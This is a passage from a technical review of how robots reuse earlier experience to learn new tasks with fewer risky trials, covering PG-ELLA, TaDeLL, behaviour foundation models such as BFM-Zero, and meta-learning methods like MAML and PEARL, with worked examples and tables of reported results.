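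Isele tested PG-ELLA on Turtlebots, small wheeled robots that had to drive to a goal. Each robot had a different constant error in its speed and steering, as poor calibration or a worn drive train might cause. In simulation, 19 source robots each learned alone for 100 iterations. Each iteration updated the policy once and required 21 trials, so the source robots used 39,900 trials in total. The 20th robot practised for 10 iterations, or 210 trials, before PG-ELLA replaced its policy with a mixture. Immediately after the replacement, it performed better than a robot learning alone, and it stayed ahead over the first 100 iterations.

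Isele started the 20th robot with the average of the 19 earlier policies instead of random parameters. This is a simple form of transfer, and it may have made the first trials safer. The errors were as likely to push a robot one way as the other, so the average should roughly suit a robot with no error. But if half the earlier robots had learned to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average policy might drive straight into it. Isele's learning curves for PG-ELLA start at the tenth iteration, so they do not show how the robot behaved in its first 210 trials.

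Isele then repeated the study with five real Turtlebots. Four served as sources and trained for only 30 iterations of 11 trials each. All four improved, but only one reached its goal. The fifth robot, which used PG-ELLA, did better than any of them, including the one with the smallest steering error. It is encouraging that the four could help another robot when most of them had not reached their own goals, but with only one target robot, some of the advantage could be luck.

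Isele describes the gains as modest. PG-ELLA reached comparable performance with 10 to 20 fewer iterations, or 210 to 420 fewer trials at the simulated rate and 110 to 220 fewer at the rate used on the real robots. Isele measured reward and did not count collisions, so the effect of these savings on safety is unknown.

A second study used simulated AR.Drone quadrotors, which had to land on a marker while a constant error pushed them sideways. Each of the 19 source drones had 100 iterations of 15 flights, and three never learned a good controller. PG-ELLA again gave the 20th drone a better policy at the tenth iteration, after 150 flights, and faster learning from then on. Isele did not repeat this study on real drones, where the three unsuccessful sources alone would have made 4,500 flights.

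### Why PG-ELLA keeps the dangerous trials

PG-ELLA needs a rough policy before it can choose a mixture, so it saves trials only once the robot is partly competent. If most failures happen early, as they did with the simulated humanoids, a method like this could save hundreds of trials but prevent very few falls.

Isele makes a related criticism in the dissertation. Early in training, a robot is probably learning what all the tasks have in common, such as that turning towards the goal helps. The components already contain this general knowledge, but the new robot has to learn it again to find out which components it needs. Isele concluded that the gains were far smaller than they could have been, and that it would be better to predict a starting policy from earlier knowledge and refine it with practice. This led to TaDeLL, which predicts the policy from a description of the task.

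Even after the savings, Isele considered the number of trials "prohibitively expensive" for a physical robot. PG-ELLA had been limited to policies that are weighted sums of a few measurements, and Isele expected more flexible policies to need even more practice.

### Keeping the old data

Keeping the recordings from earlier tasks, and not just the finished policies, can also help from the first trial. A record that a certain command moved the gripper two centimetres to the left remains useful when the goal changes, and only its reward is out of date. Before the robot starts the new task, Xie and Finn (2021), in *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences*, recalculate the reward of every old record under the new task's rules and train a policy and a critic on the results. The robot then practises the new task and learns from old and new records together.

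Some old records are misleading because the objects have changed. A push that once slid a block into place may now hit a wall. Xie and Finn therefore train a classifier to estimate whether each record could have come from the new task, and they discard the unlikely ones. In simulated tests, learning from the old records without this filter led to a worse policy.

With this method, a Franka Panda arm learned ten tasks in succession, including putting a cap on a bottle and inserting a block, in a total of 100,000 steps. This was about twice as efficient as learning each task from scratch. At five commands a second, 100,000 steps is roughly five and a half hours of motion. After 10,000 steps on a task, the arm finished on average 0.75 centimetres from the goal, compared with 1.83 centimetres when it learned from scratch. These averages exclude the first task, which had no earlier one to draw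 on.

Unlike PG-ELLA, this method changes the policy before the first real trial. Xie and Finn expected pretraining to produce better movements than a random policy, and they observed that the arm spent less time exploring places irrelevant to the task. That could well mean fewer collisions, but they measured only distance to the goal. The method needs the new task's reward as a formula to rescore old records, and it assumes that the robot stays the same.

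In their simulated experiments, performance depended on which part of the earlier experience a robot reused. In one, a robotic hand had to turn a series of ten valves, which differed in shape, friction and direction. The table gives the average success rate on each task after 50,000 steps of practice, and the results of a second experiment in which a robot inserted keys.

| Starting point for each new task | Turning valves | Inserting keys |
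|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 59% | 52% |
| Previous task's policy and critic | 50% | 63% |
| Old records only | 82% | 87% |
| Old records plus previous policy and critic | 61% | 62% |

On the valve tasks, starting from the previous policy was worse than starting from scratch. Xie and Finn suspect this is because the required direction could change from one valve to the next, so the previous policy might at first strongly favor turning the wrong way. Reusing the previous policy along with the old records also cancelled most of the benefit of the records. An old policy commits the learner to particular actions, while the learner can use old records of what happened and still choose differently.

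Sharing a policy between two robots can cause similar problems. When Bohlinger and Peters trained a single policy on both simulated humanoids at once, the G1 took 60 minutes to learn to walk instead of 13 and fell 1,760 times instead of 443. The T1 did not learn to walk within the time allowed and fell 3,792 times. The policy was not told which robot it was controlling and had to infer this from the robot's movements. This was joint training rather than transfer from a finished task, but it impaired learning on both robots, as negative transfer does.

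More experience helps mainly when it includes a task similar to the new one. Xie and Finn varied the number of tasks that a simulated robot had learned before it had to insert a key horizontally. When all the earlier tasks were vertical insertions, it succeeded 48% of the time after one task and 54% after three. With five earlier tasks, one of them horizontal, the success rate rose to 81%. Two more tasks, including a second horizontal one, raised it only to 84%.

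## Simulated experiments on predicting a policy from a description of the task

PG-ELLA can choose a mixture of shared components only after trials on the new task, but a description of the task could allow an earlier choice. Engineers usually know a robot's mass and arm length before they switch it on, and robots with similar bodies often need similar policies. *Using Task Features for Zero-Shot Knowledge Transfer in Lifelong Learning* (Isele, Rostami and Eaton, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm called Task Descriptors for Lifelong Learning (TaDeLL). A journal version, *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning* (Rostami, Isele and Eaton, 2020), added new theory and more tests.

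### How TaDeLL works

TaDeLL keeps PG-ELLA's formula for the policy and adds a similar one for the description:

θ = L s

φ(m) = D s

As before, θ is the policy, L holds the shared components and s is the mixture. The description is m, and the task descriptor φ(m) represents it as a list of numbers. D is a second table, whose columns are components of descriptors. Because both formulas use the same s, each column of D corresponds to a column of L. For example, if one column of D represents extra pole length, the corresponding column of L holds the policy change needed for a longer pole.

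Training looks for values of L, D and s that make the following total small:

average over tasks of [loss(L s) + ρ‖φ(m) − D s‖² + μ‖s‖₁] + λ(‖L‖² + ‖D‖²)

The loss is low when the policy earns a high return. The next term is the squared distance between the true descriptor and the one rebuilt from D, weighted by ρ. ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in s, and penalizing it with the sparsity weight μ pushes those entries towards zero. The last term keeps the numbers in both tables small.

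TaDeLL handles tasks one at a time, as they arrive, using the same four steps as PG-ELLA with two changes. The mixture s must fit both the descriptor and the rough policy from practice, and the algorithm adjusts D as well as L. In the 2016 version, the first trials on a new task are random.

The robots that supply the training tasks therefore still go through the dangerous early phase. Only a robot that arrives later can skip it. For that robot, TaDeLL finds the s that minimises

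‖φ(m) − D s‖² + μ‖s‖₁

and returns L s as the policy. Statisticians call this kind of minimisation LASSO.

Here is an invented example with two descriptor numbers, which might be a robot's mass and arm length on some scale. The descriptor is (0.5, 2) and μ is 0.1. D is the identity table, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so we can find each entry of s separately. The first entry minimises (0.5 − s₁)² + 0.1 × s₁, which is lowest at s₁ = 0.45. In the same way, s₂ = 1.95. If the rows of L are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the policy is:

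θ = (2 × 0.45 + 1 × 1.95, 0 × 0.45 + 3 × 1.95) = (2.85, 5.85)

Suppose a second robot has the same mass and arm length but much less friction in its joints. Its descriptor is also (0.5, 2), so it gets the same policy, (2.85, 5.85), even if commands that steady the first robot make the second swing out of control. This is the same problem as the delivery robot's low and tall loads, and better values of L and D cannot solve it.

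### What the theorems leave unproved

The prediction works only if the descriptor leads to the right s. Isele and colleagues support this step with two theorems about LASSO. The first uses the mutual coherence of a table, M, which is the greatest similarity between any two of its columns. It is 0 if all the columns are at right angles and 1 if two of them point the same way. Similar columns in D are a problem because the algorithm may pick the wrong one, whose partner in L could be very different. Suppose the true s has n entries that are not zero, and the descriptor contains an error of size at most ε. If M is small enough, the estimate ŝ satisfies:

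‖s − ŝ‖² ≤ 4ε² / (1 − M(4n − 1))

With n = 2, ε = 0.1 and M = 0.1, the estimate differs from the true s by at most about 0.37. With M = 0.2, the denominator is negative, so the theorem gives no bound.

The second theorem bounds the error by a constant times √(n log k / d), where k is the number of components and d is the number of known values. When TaDeLL trains on a task, it has both the rough policy and the descriptor, so d is larger and the bound is tighter than with either alone. When it predicts, it has only the descriptor. Isele and colleagues conclude that the descriptor should have at least as many numbers as the policy has parameters for the two to give equally tight estimates. Their simulated quadrotor doesn't meet this condition, since its descriptor has four numbers and a full linear policy would need at least one parameter for each of its six state variables. The predictions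 for it were still good, so the rule is not a strict requirement. But a neural network with 100,000 parameters would need a descriptor of at least 100,000 numbers to satisfy it, which is impractical.

In the journal version, Rostami and colleagues analyze how many training tasks are enough. For large numbers of tasks, T, their error bound shrinks in proportion to √(log T / T). By that formula, halving the bound reached at 40 tasks would take nearly 240 tasks. They then multiply the probability that the tables are accurate by the probability that the descriptor leads to the right s. The resulting formula contains constants that depend on the problem, so it doesn't give a success rate for any particular robot. They also prove that the tables stabilize, with each new task changing them by an amount proportional to 1/T, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee better predictions.

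These results all concern the accuracy of s or of the tables. They assume that policies and descriptors share a sparse s, and this assumption fails if the descriptor omits friction that matters. They also do not show that a small error in the parameters causes only a small loss of performance. In the example above, the sparsity penalty alone moved the policy from (3, 6) to (2.85, 5.85). A robot that needs a first parameter of at least 2.9 to stay upright would fall, even though neither parameter is off by more than 5%.

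Rostami and colleagues introduce the theory as a reason why descriptors can "enable zero-shot transfer to new tasks safely". The theorems do not cover failures, constraints or dangerous states. At most, they make it more plausible that the predicted policy will resemble a trained one.

### Results on simulated machines

The main experiments used three standard control problems. A controller had to push a mass attached to a spring and a damper until it rested at a set position, move a cart to balance a pole, or turn the handlebars of a rolling bicycle to keep the bicycle upright. Isele and colleagues created 40 versions of each problem by varying physical properties such as masses and lengths. These properties also served as the descriptors. Each session lasted up to 30 iterations, with runs of 100 steps. The reward depended on the distance between the current state and the goal.

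They then created 40 new versions of each problem and predicted a policy for each from its descriptor. On all three problems, the predicted policies earned a higher average reward than an ordinary policy-gradient learner did after training on the new tasks, which is a large jumpstart. The predicted policies were also good starting points for further training. The bicycle policies were already close to the best possible, while the pole-balancing policies continued to improve.

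TaDeLL also did better than PG-ELLA on every problem when both learned from trials. The descriptor helps here by correcting some of the error in a rough policy learned in a short session.

Simply copying a policy would not have worked as well. In the dissertation, Isele trained policies on 25 versions of each system and then tried each policy on the other versions. The table shows average rewards, where values closer to zero are better.

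| Simulated system | Policy trained on that version | Policy copied from another version |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and mass | −2.37 | −2.45 |
| Cart and pole | −13.69 | −15.91 |
| Bicycle | −8.1 | −9.9 |
| Quadrotor | −2.31 | −2.73 |

For the pole and the quadrotor, a copied policy was about as good as a random one, even though the versions differed only in their physical properties. This suggests that a policy for one pole is often not a reasonable start for another, and that the old experience becomes useful when combined with a description of the task.

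The main comparison was with a 2015 method by Sinapov and colleagues, which uses task descriptions to choose which old policy to copy. It first copies every policy to every other task, trains it there for a few steps, and records the average gain in reward over a learner without transfer. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this gain from the differences between the two tasks' descriptors. For a new task, it copies the policy with the highest predicted gain. With 40 tasks there are 1,560 ordered pairs to test, and on a real robot each test would also risk a fall. TaDeLL needed about a hundredth of the computing time.

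TaDeLL made better predictions than this method on all three problems, especially on pole balancing. Isele and colleagues explain that the best policies for different poles vary so much that the other method may have no suitable policy to copy. TaDeLL can mix components to produce a policy that no earlier task used. Isele and colleagues had to adapt the other method to tasks that arrive one after another, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

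The quadrotor test used a model of the aircraft's motion that other researchers had checked against physical quadrotors. The descriptor was the aircraft's arm length and three numbers for its resistance to rotation. TaDeLL's predicted controllers kept new quadrotors stable about as well as controllers trained on those quadrotors. This is the most relevant of the four results for robot owners, because a quadrotor that starts with random commands is likely to crash. But no real quadrotor flew with a predicted policy in these experiments.

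### Missing descriptors and fewer tasks

Isele and colleagues also tested incomplete descriptions. For the spring and mass, they tried every combination of the three descriptor numbers (mass, spring stiffness and damper strength). Predictions were generally better when the description included more of these numbers.

Rostami and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 simulated robot arms, each with eight joints and described by 24 numbers. The task was to predict the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles, so it involved no policy. For 200 new arms, TaDeLL's mean squared error was 0.159 from the description alone, compared with 0.70 for a learner that trained on ten measurements from each new arm. Leaving out the numbers for the twist between neighbouring joints did more harm than leaving out the others.

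The test is less informative about danger because it uses a spring and mass. A mass on a spring with a damper comes to rest by itself, so a poor prediction lowers the reward somewhat but seldom causes anything like a fall. Missing descriptors could be much worse for a pole, but neither paper reports such a test on the pole, the bicycle or the quadrotor.

Predictions also improved with the number of training tasks for both the spring-mass system and the robot arms. The improvement was steadier when the algorithm could revisit all the tasks together instead of learning them one by one.

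Training on those tasks would take many trials on physical robots. TaDeLL trained on tasks drawn at random, with repeats, until all 40 had come up at least once. If each task is equally likely at every draw, this takes about 171 sessions on average, or up to 5,100 iterations. At the 11 trials per iteration that Isele used with the real Turtlebots, 5,100 iterations would take more than 56,000 trials. A company with thousands of similar robots might find this worthwhile, but a laboratory with five almost certainly would not, unless it did the training in simulation.

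### How much this says about danger

These experiments provide good evidence for a jumpstart but much weaker evidence about failures, because Isele and colleagues measured average reward and did not count how often the pole fell or the bicycle tipped over. High scores on most poles could outweigh an immediate fall on one, as with any policy chosen for its average performance.

The descriptors were also exact, because the researchers copied them from the simulator's settings. With a physical robot, an engineer has to measure or estimate these properties. If the second number in the worked example is really 2 but the engineer records 2.2, the policy changes from (2.85, 5.85) to (3.05, 6.45). The algorithm gives no warning, because 2.2 is an ordinary value. Properties can also change after the measurement, for example, when a gear wears or someone attaches a new tool.

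The new tasks probably resembled the training tasks closely, since both came from the same simulated systems. This is a reasonable first test, but it provides little evidence about how the method would work on a robot much heavier than any used in training. A linear formula would still produce a policy for that robot, and the output would look no different from a well-supported prediction.

In the dissertation, Isele names two major limitations. The method needs a description of the task, and it is restricted to linear policies, which are weighted sums of measurements, as in PG-ELLA. A linear policy can balance a pole near the upright position, but it cannot use a camera image to choose between stepping over an obstacle and walking around it.

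A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network, would remove the second limitation. An engineer could replace the tables D and L with a hypernetwork trained to turn descriptors into neural-network policies. It could capture relationships that a linear formula misses, such as a mass that matters only when the arm is long. But it would still give two robots with the same descriptor the same policy, so it would not solve the friction problem.

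### Describing the goal instead of the robot

TaDeLL's experiments varied the machine and kept the goal fixed. Since 2025, the most ambitious work has described what the robot should do instead of how it is built, mostly keeping the machine the same. It uses behaviour foundation models, each a single large policy that can perform many behaviours and is told which one to perform by a short list of numbers, z. Given a new reward, the model calculates z and acts without further training.

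*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example, and trained such a model for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The model learns two functions. B(s′) summarises a state s′ of the robot's body as a list of numbers. F(s, a, z) gives a list of the same length, which summarises where the robot is likely to go if it takes action a in state s and then follows instruction z. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results estimates how often the robot will visit s′, with later visits counting for less.

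This makes it possible to handle a new reward without training. The future reward is the sum, over all states, of the expected visits to a state times the reward there. F does not depend on s′, so it can come outside the sum, and what remains is an average over stored states:

z = average of r(s′) × B(s′)

In an invented example, the training data contain two crouching states with B = (1, 0) and two standing states with B = (0, 1). A reward of 1 for crouching and 0 for standing gives z = (0.5, 0), and swapping the rewards gives z = (0, 0.5). The policy was trained in simulation on many values of z, so it should be able to act on either.

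The calculation relies on the features in B. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that these methods approximate a new reward as a weighted sum of learned features, and that their performance depends heavily on them. If the features do not distinguish a safe crouch from one that strains the knees, no choice of z can specify the safe one. TaDeLL has the same problem with friction.

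Unguided practice seldom teaches a humanoid anything useful, because its body is unstable and has many joints. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) addressed this by steering practice towards recorded human movement, and *BFM-Zero* builds on that method. The training data for *BFM-Zero* included 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. Its training also varied the simulator's physics and penalised movements that could damage the hardware, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

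Some of the simulation results are worrying for safety. Calculating z requires a random sample of stored states, so the same reward can produce different policies. Performance was fairly consistent with a reward for slow walking, but with a reward apparently meant to make the robot stand still, a few of the policies did very badly. An operator who tests one z and then recalculates it before the next job might get a worse policy from the same reward. Saving the tested z and reusing it would avoid this.

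### Trials on real humanoids

Li and colleagues ran one trained model on a real G1 without further learning. The robot followed recorded dances and sports movements, moved between target poses, and performed tasks specified by rewards for walking speed, arm height and sitting. The researchers could also combine rewards, for example to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. When people pushed it, kicked it or dragged it to the ground, it recovered its balance or stood up again.

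This is much stronger evidence than TaDeLL's, because a real humanoid performed new tasks competently at the first attempt. The long training in simulation probably accounts for most of this success, and calculating z then selects among behaviours the robot already has. The owner still gets a competent first attempt, as long as the new task lies within that range of behaviours.

The hardware trials do not show how often the robot fails. Li and colleagues describe them as a qualitative check on a few selected tasks and do not report the number of falls in their main account.

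Later models give the robot more information about its surroundings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera in *P-BFM*, so the same instruction can produce a normal step on flat ground and a higher one at an obstacle. They also ran their model on a real G1. One of their measures is how often the robot returns close to its intended heading and speed within five seconds of a disturbance. This is closer to a measure of safety than average reward is, but it does not count falls in ordinary use. A depth camera can supply some details missing from a task description, such as the height of a step, but not how slippery the step is.

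According to *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), B in the G1 controller takes only the state of the robot's own body as input, so it cannot represent a reward that depends on a door, a cube or a contact force. For example, an operator can ask for a raised arm but not for a gentle push.

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly solved this by including the position of a box and whether each hand is touching it. The robot succeeded in 94.3% of ordinary carrying trials and 89.3% of trials in which it had fallen, compared with 1.3% after falls for a planning-based method. The paper also showed carrying, pushing and kicking on a real G1. The robot still failed in about six of every 100 ordinary carrying trials, and the figure does not distinguish a dropped box from a fall. The model registers contact but not force, so it still cannot take an instruction to press lightly.

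Moving to a different robot takes more than a new z. *CrossBFM* (2026) trains a second humanoid body to use the same system of instructions as the first, so it can respond to the same rewards, target poses and recorded movements. This helps a company that changes its hardware, but each body needs its own learned B, whereas TaDeLL needs only a list of measurements.

A trial in *BFM-Zero* shows how a policy can fail when its instruction, z, omits something important. Li and colleagues fixed a four-kilogram weight to the real G1's torso and had the robot stand on one leg. They calculated z from the target pose, which is the same with or without the weight. The policy had some chance to compensate, because training had included variations in mass and its inputs included the robot's recent movements. The robot still lost stability and hit something within five seconds. The researchers then searched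 for a better z without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

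## Experiments on adapting after one or a few trials

Li and colleagues had to search for a better instruction after their humanoid lost its balance. Meta-learning prepares a robot in advance to make such corrections from experience, which can provide information that a task description leaves out.

### How MAML works

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It looks for starting parameters θ from which a single ordinary learning step works well on any task in a family. For task i, the inner step is:

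θᵢ = θ − α × gradient of Lᵢ at θ

Lᵢ is the loss on task i, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the return, and α is the step size. The outer objective is to choose the θ that minimises:

L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + … over all the training tasks

The objective measures the loss at the adapted parameters θᵢ, but training changes only the shared starting point θ. In each round, the learner draws a batch of tasks, takes the inner step on each, runs the adapted policies, and shifts θ in the direction that would have improved them.

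In an invented example, a policy has one parameter, θ, and the loss is (θ − c)², where c is the best setting for the task. The training tasks have values of c spread evenly from −4 to 4, so meta-training settles on θ = 0. The gradient is 2(θ − c), and the step size α is 0.25. For a new task with c = 3, one inner step moves θ from 0 to 1.5 and cuts the loss from 9 to 2.25. For a task with c = 10, far from the training tasks, it moves θ from 0 to 5 and cuts the loss from 100 to 25. Both losses fall by three quarters, but the loss on the second task after the update is still higher than the loss on the first task before it.

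### What happens before the update

The robot collects the data for the inner step with its starting policy, so the safety of this first trial depends entirely on that policy. In the example, the starting policy has losses of 9 and 100. MAML's objective does not measure how well the starting policy performs, as a second invented example shows. Task A has the loss (θ − 3)², task B has the loss 2(θ + 3)², and α is again 0.25.

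| Starting point | A before update | A after | B before update | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −1, the lowest total loss without adapting | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| θ = 3, the lowest total loss after adapting | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 |

MAML would start at θ = 3. On task B, the first trial would have a very high loss of 72, but one update would fully correct the policy. The objective counts only the loss after the update, so it leaves out the bad first trial. A robot that broke during that trial could not make the update. A designer could add the starting policy's loss to the objective, although the robot might then adapt less well on some tasks.

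In one of the original movement experiments, all of which were simulated, a two-legged runner had to run either forwards or backwards, and its policy was not told which. Its average return was −50.69 before any update, 293.19 after one and 313.48 after two. No policy could have done well in both directions before the robot had some evidence about which one earned reward.

"One-shot" can be misleading here, because one update used 20 runs of 200 steps each, all with the unadapted policy. In a related task, a simulated four-legged robot had to match a target speed and lost reward for every step at the wrong speed. Like Smith and colleagues' first reward, this one favored failure, because the robot could lose less by ending a run early. Finn and colleagues had to add a bonus for each time step to stop it from doing so.

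### Moving the exploration to a simulator

Meta-training takes many trials. Finn and colleagues used up to 500 rounds of 40 tasks with 20 runs per task, or 400,000 runs with unadapted policies, plus the runs with adapted ones. A critic could say that meta-learning greatly increases the random exploration it was supposed to avoid.

The usual reply is that this exploration can take place in a simulator and one round of meta-training can serve many robots. This is a good reply if the simulator is adequate. Adaptation may also correct some of the simulator's errors, because the learner can treat the real robot as one more task. But the first trial on a real robot still uses a policy trained without any experience on that robot.

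Some researchers have done the exploration on hardware. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a small six-legged robot on about 30 minutes of real movement on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot acted at random throughout, and a separate safety policy only kept it inside the test area. At ten commands a second, this comes to about 54,000 random commands. A full-sized humanoid almost certainly would not survive that, though a tiny robot may.

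### Inferring a hidden description

A robot can also adapt without changing its policy's parameters if the policy takes an extra input, z, a short list of numbers that describes the task. This z comes from the robot's recent experience, unlike the instruction z in *BFM-Zero*, which comes from a known reward. Nobody has to decide in advance whether z should represent friction, weight or something else.

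PEARL, an algorithm that Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, applied to a real arm, works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, the robot draws z at random from a broad range of possibilities.
2. It completes a trial with the policy for that z.
3. A neural network called the encoder turns each recorded step into a guess about z, with a variance that expresses how uncertain the guess is. The algorithm combines the guesses, giving more weight to the more certain ones.
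4. The robot draws a new z from the combined estimate and tries again.

Suppose one step gives an estimate of z = 2 with a variance of 1, and another gives z = 4 with a variance of 3. Leaving aside the initial range, the combined estimate is 2.5 with a variance of 0.75. It is closer to the more certain estimate and more certain than either. PEARL still draws the first z at random, before it has any data from the new task, so it has the same problem as MAML in the first trial.

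Other methods update their estimate during a trial. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot identifies a change in its body within half a second and adjusts its gait. One version of the method estimates physical measurements and another estimates learned numbers that have no fixed meaning. Both performed almost as well as a policy that received the true description.

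In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) gave a policy a memory that spans many seconds and carries over from one trial to the next. They trained the policy on randomly generated simulated robots with legs or wheels. Their objective is the total reward over all trials, so it penalizes a bad first trial, which MAML's objective does not.

They then tested the policy on ten simulated robots that it had not trained on. The score measures progress towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum.

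| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| Long memory, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Long memory, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, with a description of the body | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Trained on the robot being tested | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A few seconds of experience helped more than a description of the body, at least for a policy with a short memory. This supports inferring from movement rather than predicting from a description alone, although the experiment did not test a long memory and a description together.

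The same policy also controlled four kinds of real robot, including the G1 and the larger H1 humanoid, and adapted within seconds. It coped with a locked knee, which it had never encountered in training, and with stilts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first attempts sometimes fail, and present the policy's ability to learn from early falls as a strength. That ability helps the robot learn quickly, but each fall could be expensive on a real H1.

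### Demonstrations in place of exploration

In one-shot imitation, a person demonstrates the new task once and the robot infers what to do from it. The demonstration replaces the trial that MAML and PEARL run before adapting, so this approach addresses their weakness most directly. It requires someone who can perform the task safely with the robot, which is much easier with an arm than with a humanoid that can fall.

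Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion*, tested a version with 20 demonstrations per task on a KUKA arm. A person gave the demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller, and an encoder like PEARL's turned the recordings into z. The policy had trained on recordings from 11 other plugs and sockets. Without any trial-and-error practice, it succeeded in all 100 attempts on six of nine new tasks, and in 99, 99 and 75 out of 100 on the other three.

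Zhao and colleagues also chose three tasks that were unlike the training tasks. From demonstrations alone, the arm inserted a network card in 100 out of 100 attempts, a memory module in 82 and a complex shape in 77. Less than half an hour of practice on each of the last two raised both to 100. They considered training from scratch impractical for the memory module because an untrained policy could easily damage the circuit board. The arm's 25 minutes of practice with the module damaged neither the module nor the board. This is one of the clearest cases in which earlier experience made it possible to practise a delicate task on real hardware.

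The earlier experience included about 500 reinforcement-learning trials on hardware for each of the 11 training tasks, or 5,500 in total. Zhao and colleagues argue that factories could use recordings from robots already at work, which would make the number of trials much less of a concern.

### Adaptation on physical robots

The earlier hardware studies differ greatly in how much experience the robot needed on the new task.

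| Study | Robot | Real experience used to adapt | Failures while adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagabandi and colleagues | Six-legged millirobot | Less than a second | No count |
| Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* | Minitaur | 50 runs, 150 seconds in total | No count |
| Schoettler and colleagues | Sawyer arm | Fewer than 20 attempts | Success rate, but no count of excessive forces |
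| Zhao and colleagues | KUKA arm | 20 demonstrations, then up to 27 minutes of practice | Success rate, and no damage during practice with the memory module |

Nagabandi and colleagues adapted a model of the robot's movements instead of a policy. At every time step, the robot updated the model with its last few observations, planned its next action with the updated model, and then went back to the original. It could follow a path after losing a leg, on a slope or while pulling a load, although its training had included none of these conditions. A model without meta-learning did much worse in them. Adaptation made little difference on the three training surfaces, and the adaptive robot followed a figure-eight path on turf less accurately than the robot without meta-learning.

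This robot adapted as it moved instead of in separate trials, which greatly shortens the time it spends with an unsuitable model. But the experiment measured how closely it followed the path, so we cannot tell from the results how often it got stuck or overturned.

Song and colleagues trained a policy for the four-legged Minitaur in simulation and then changed the real robot. In one test, they lowered the supply voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts and put a 500-gram weight on one side, which made the robot veer to the right. In another, they replaced its rubber feet with tennis balls so that it slipped. The robot adapted in five rounds of ten runs, with each run testing a random variation of its current policy. After each round, it switched to the variation with the highest reward. Adapting doubled the return in the test with the weight and low voltage.

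Before adapting, though, the policy did about as well as one from plain domain randomisation, so meta-learning made the robot learn faster but did not improve its first trial. Song and colleagues also tried the original, gradient-based form of MAML with the same number of runs. It did not improve the policy in the first test and made it worse on the tennis balls, probably because noise on the real robot made the gradient estimates unreliable.

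Their own method tolerates failures instead of avoiding them. The supporting theorem still holds if a limited number of runs score arbitrarily badly, as long as the robot tries enough variations in each round. A fall adds only one bad score out of ten, but it may also damage a leg that the owner has to repair.

Schoettler and colleagues used PEARL to insert an electrical plug and to fit a gear onto a shaft. After training in simulation, the policy succeeded in only about 20% of its first attempts on new simulated tasks. The real arm learned each task in fewer than 20 attempts, or at most about 200 seconds of motion given its step length and speed. It then succeeded every time, even when the researchers shifted the assumed socket position by up to three millimetres. A soft actor-critic learner trained from scratch for two hours and 20 minutes never succeeded with the three-millimetre error,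 although some of the difference may arise because the part was fixed rigidly to the gripper during its training.

A hand-written spiral search, which involved no learning, also did well. It inserted the plug every time but succeeded in only 80% to 84% of attempts with the gear.

Safeguards outside the learned policy kept missed insertions from causing damage. The arm normally stopped a movement if the force exceeded ten newtons, and the controller pushed it back if it left a cylinder three centimetres in radius and four centimetres high. These limits protected the arm from the first attempt, whether or not the policy had adapted. The study is therefore good evidence that meta-learning reduces the number of trials needed, but much of the safety of those trials came from the force limits and the small workspace.

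Schoettler and colleagues believe that in simulation the arm mainly learned how to explore. When they removed the randomness from the adapted policy, its success rate with the largest plug error fell from 100% to 44%. The arm was still exploring on the real task, but with small searching movements around the hole.

### Tasks unlike the training tasks

The invented task with c = 10 suggests that adaptation should weaken as the new task moves away from the training tasks. The hardware results only partly support this. Song and colleagues' robot adapted to 10 volts although it had trained only at 14.8 volts or above. Schoettler and colleagues trained on square blocks in simulation and succeeded with a real plug and a gear.

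But the range of training tasks matters a lot. When Schoettler and colleagues left out variation in the arm's starting position, small errors on the real robot moved the arm to places where the policy kept driving it away from the goal. With too much variation, the arm sometimes never succeeded during adaptation, so it had nothing to learn from, because only success was rewarded.

Larger changes can require much more real experience. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot had to walk either with a 15-kilogram load or on an oil-coated plastic sheet. Its original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The researchers used 20 different policies to collect about half an hour of real data for each condition, then used the data to correct a learned model of the robot's movements. They continued training the policy on the model's predictions, as Wu and colleagues did in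 *DayDreamer*. The new policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. The robot may well have fallen during data collection, given that the original policy had failed every trial.

Even a policy trained on many bodies can fail often on a new one. *PolyMorph* (2026) reports that its policy, trained on robots with two, three and four legs, succeeded in seven of ten trials on a real three-legged robot with a configuration not used in training. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Reporting the failures is still clearly better than reporting only the average reward.

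### Making the adaptation trials safe

Safe meta-reinforcement learning aims to adapt quickly while limiting harm. The limit protects the early phase only if it applies to every policy the robot uses while adapting, not just to the adapted policy. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that a method by Cho and Sun guarantees a safe adapted policy but does not address exploration during adaptation. A later method by Xu and Zhu guarantees safe exploration but assumes that the robot already knows the new task.

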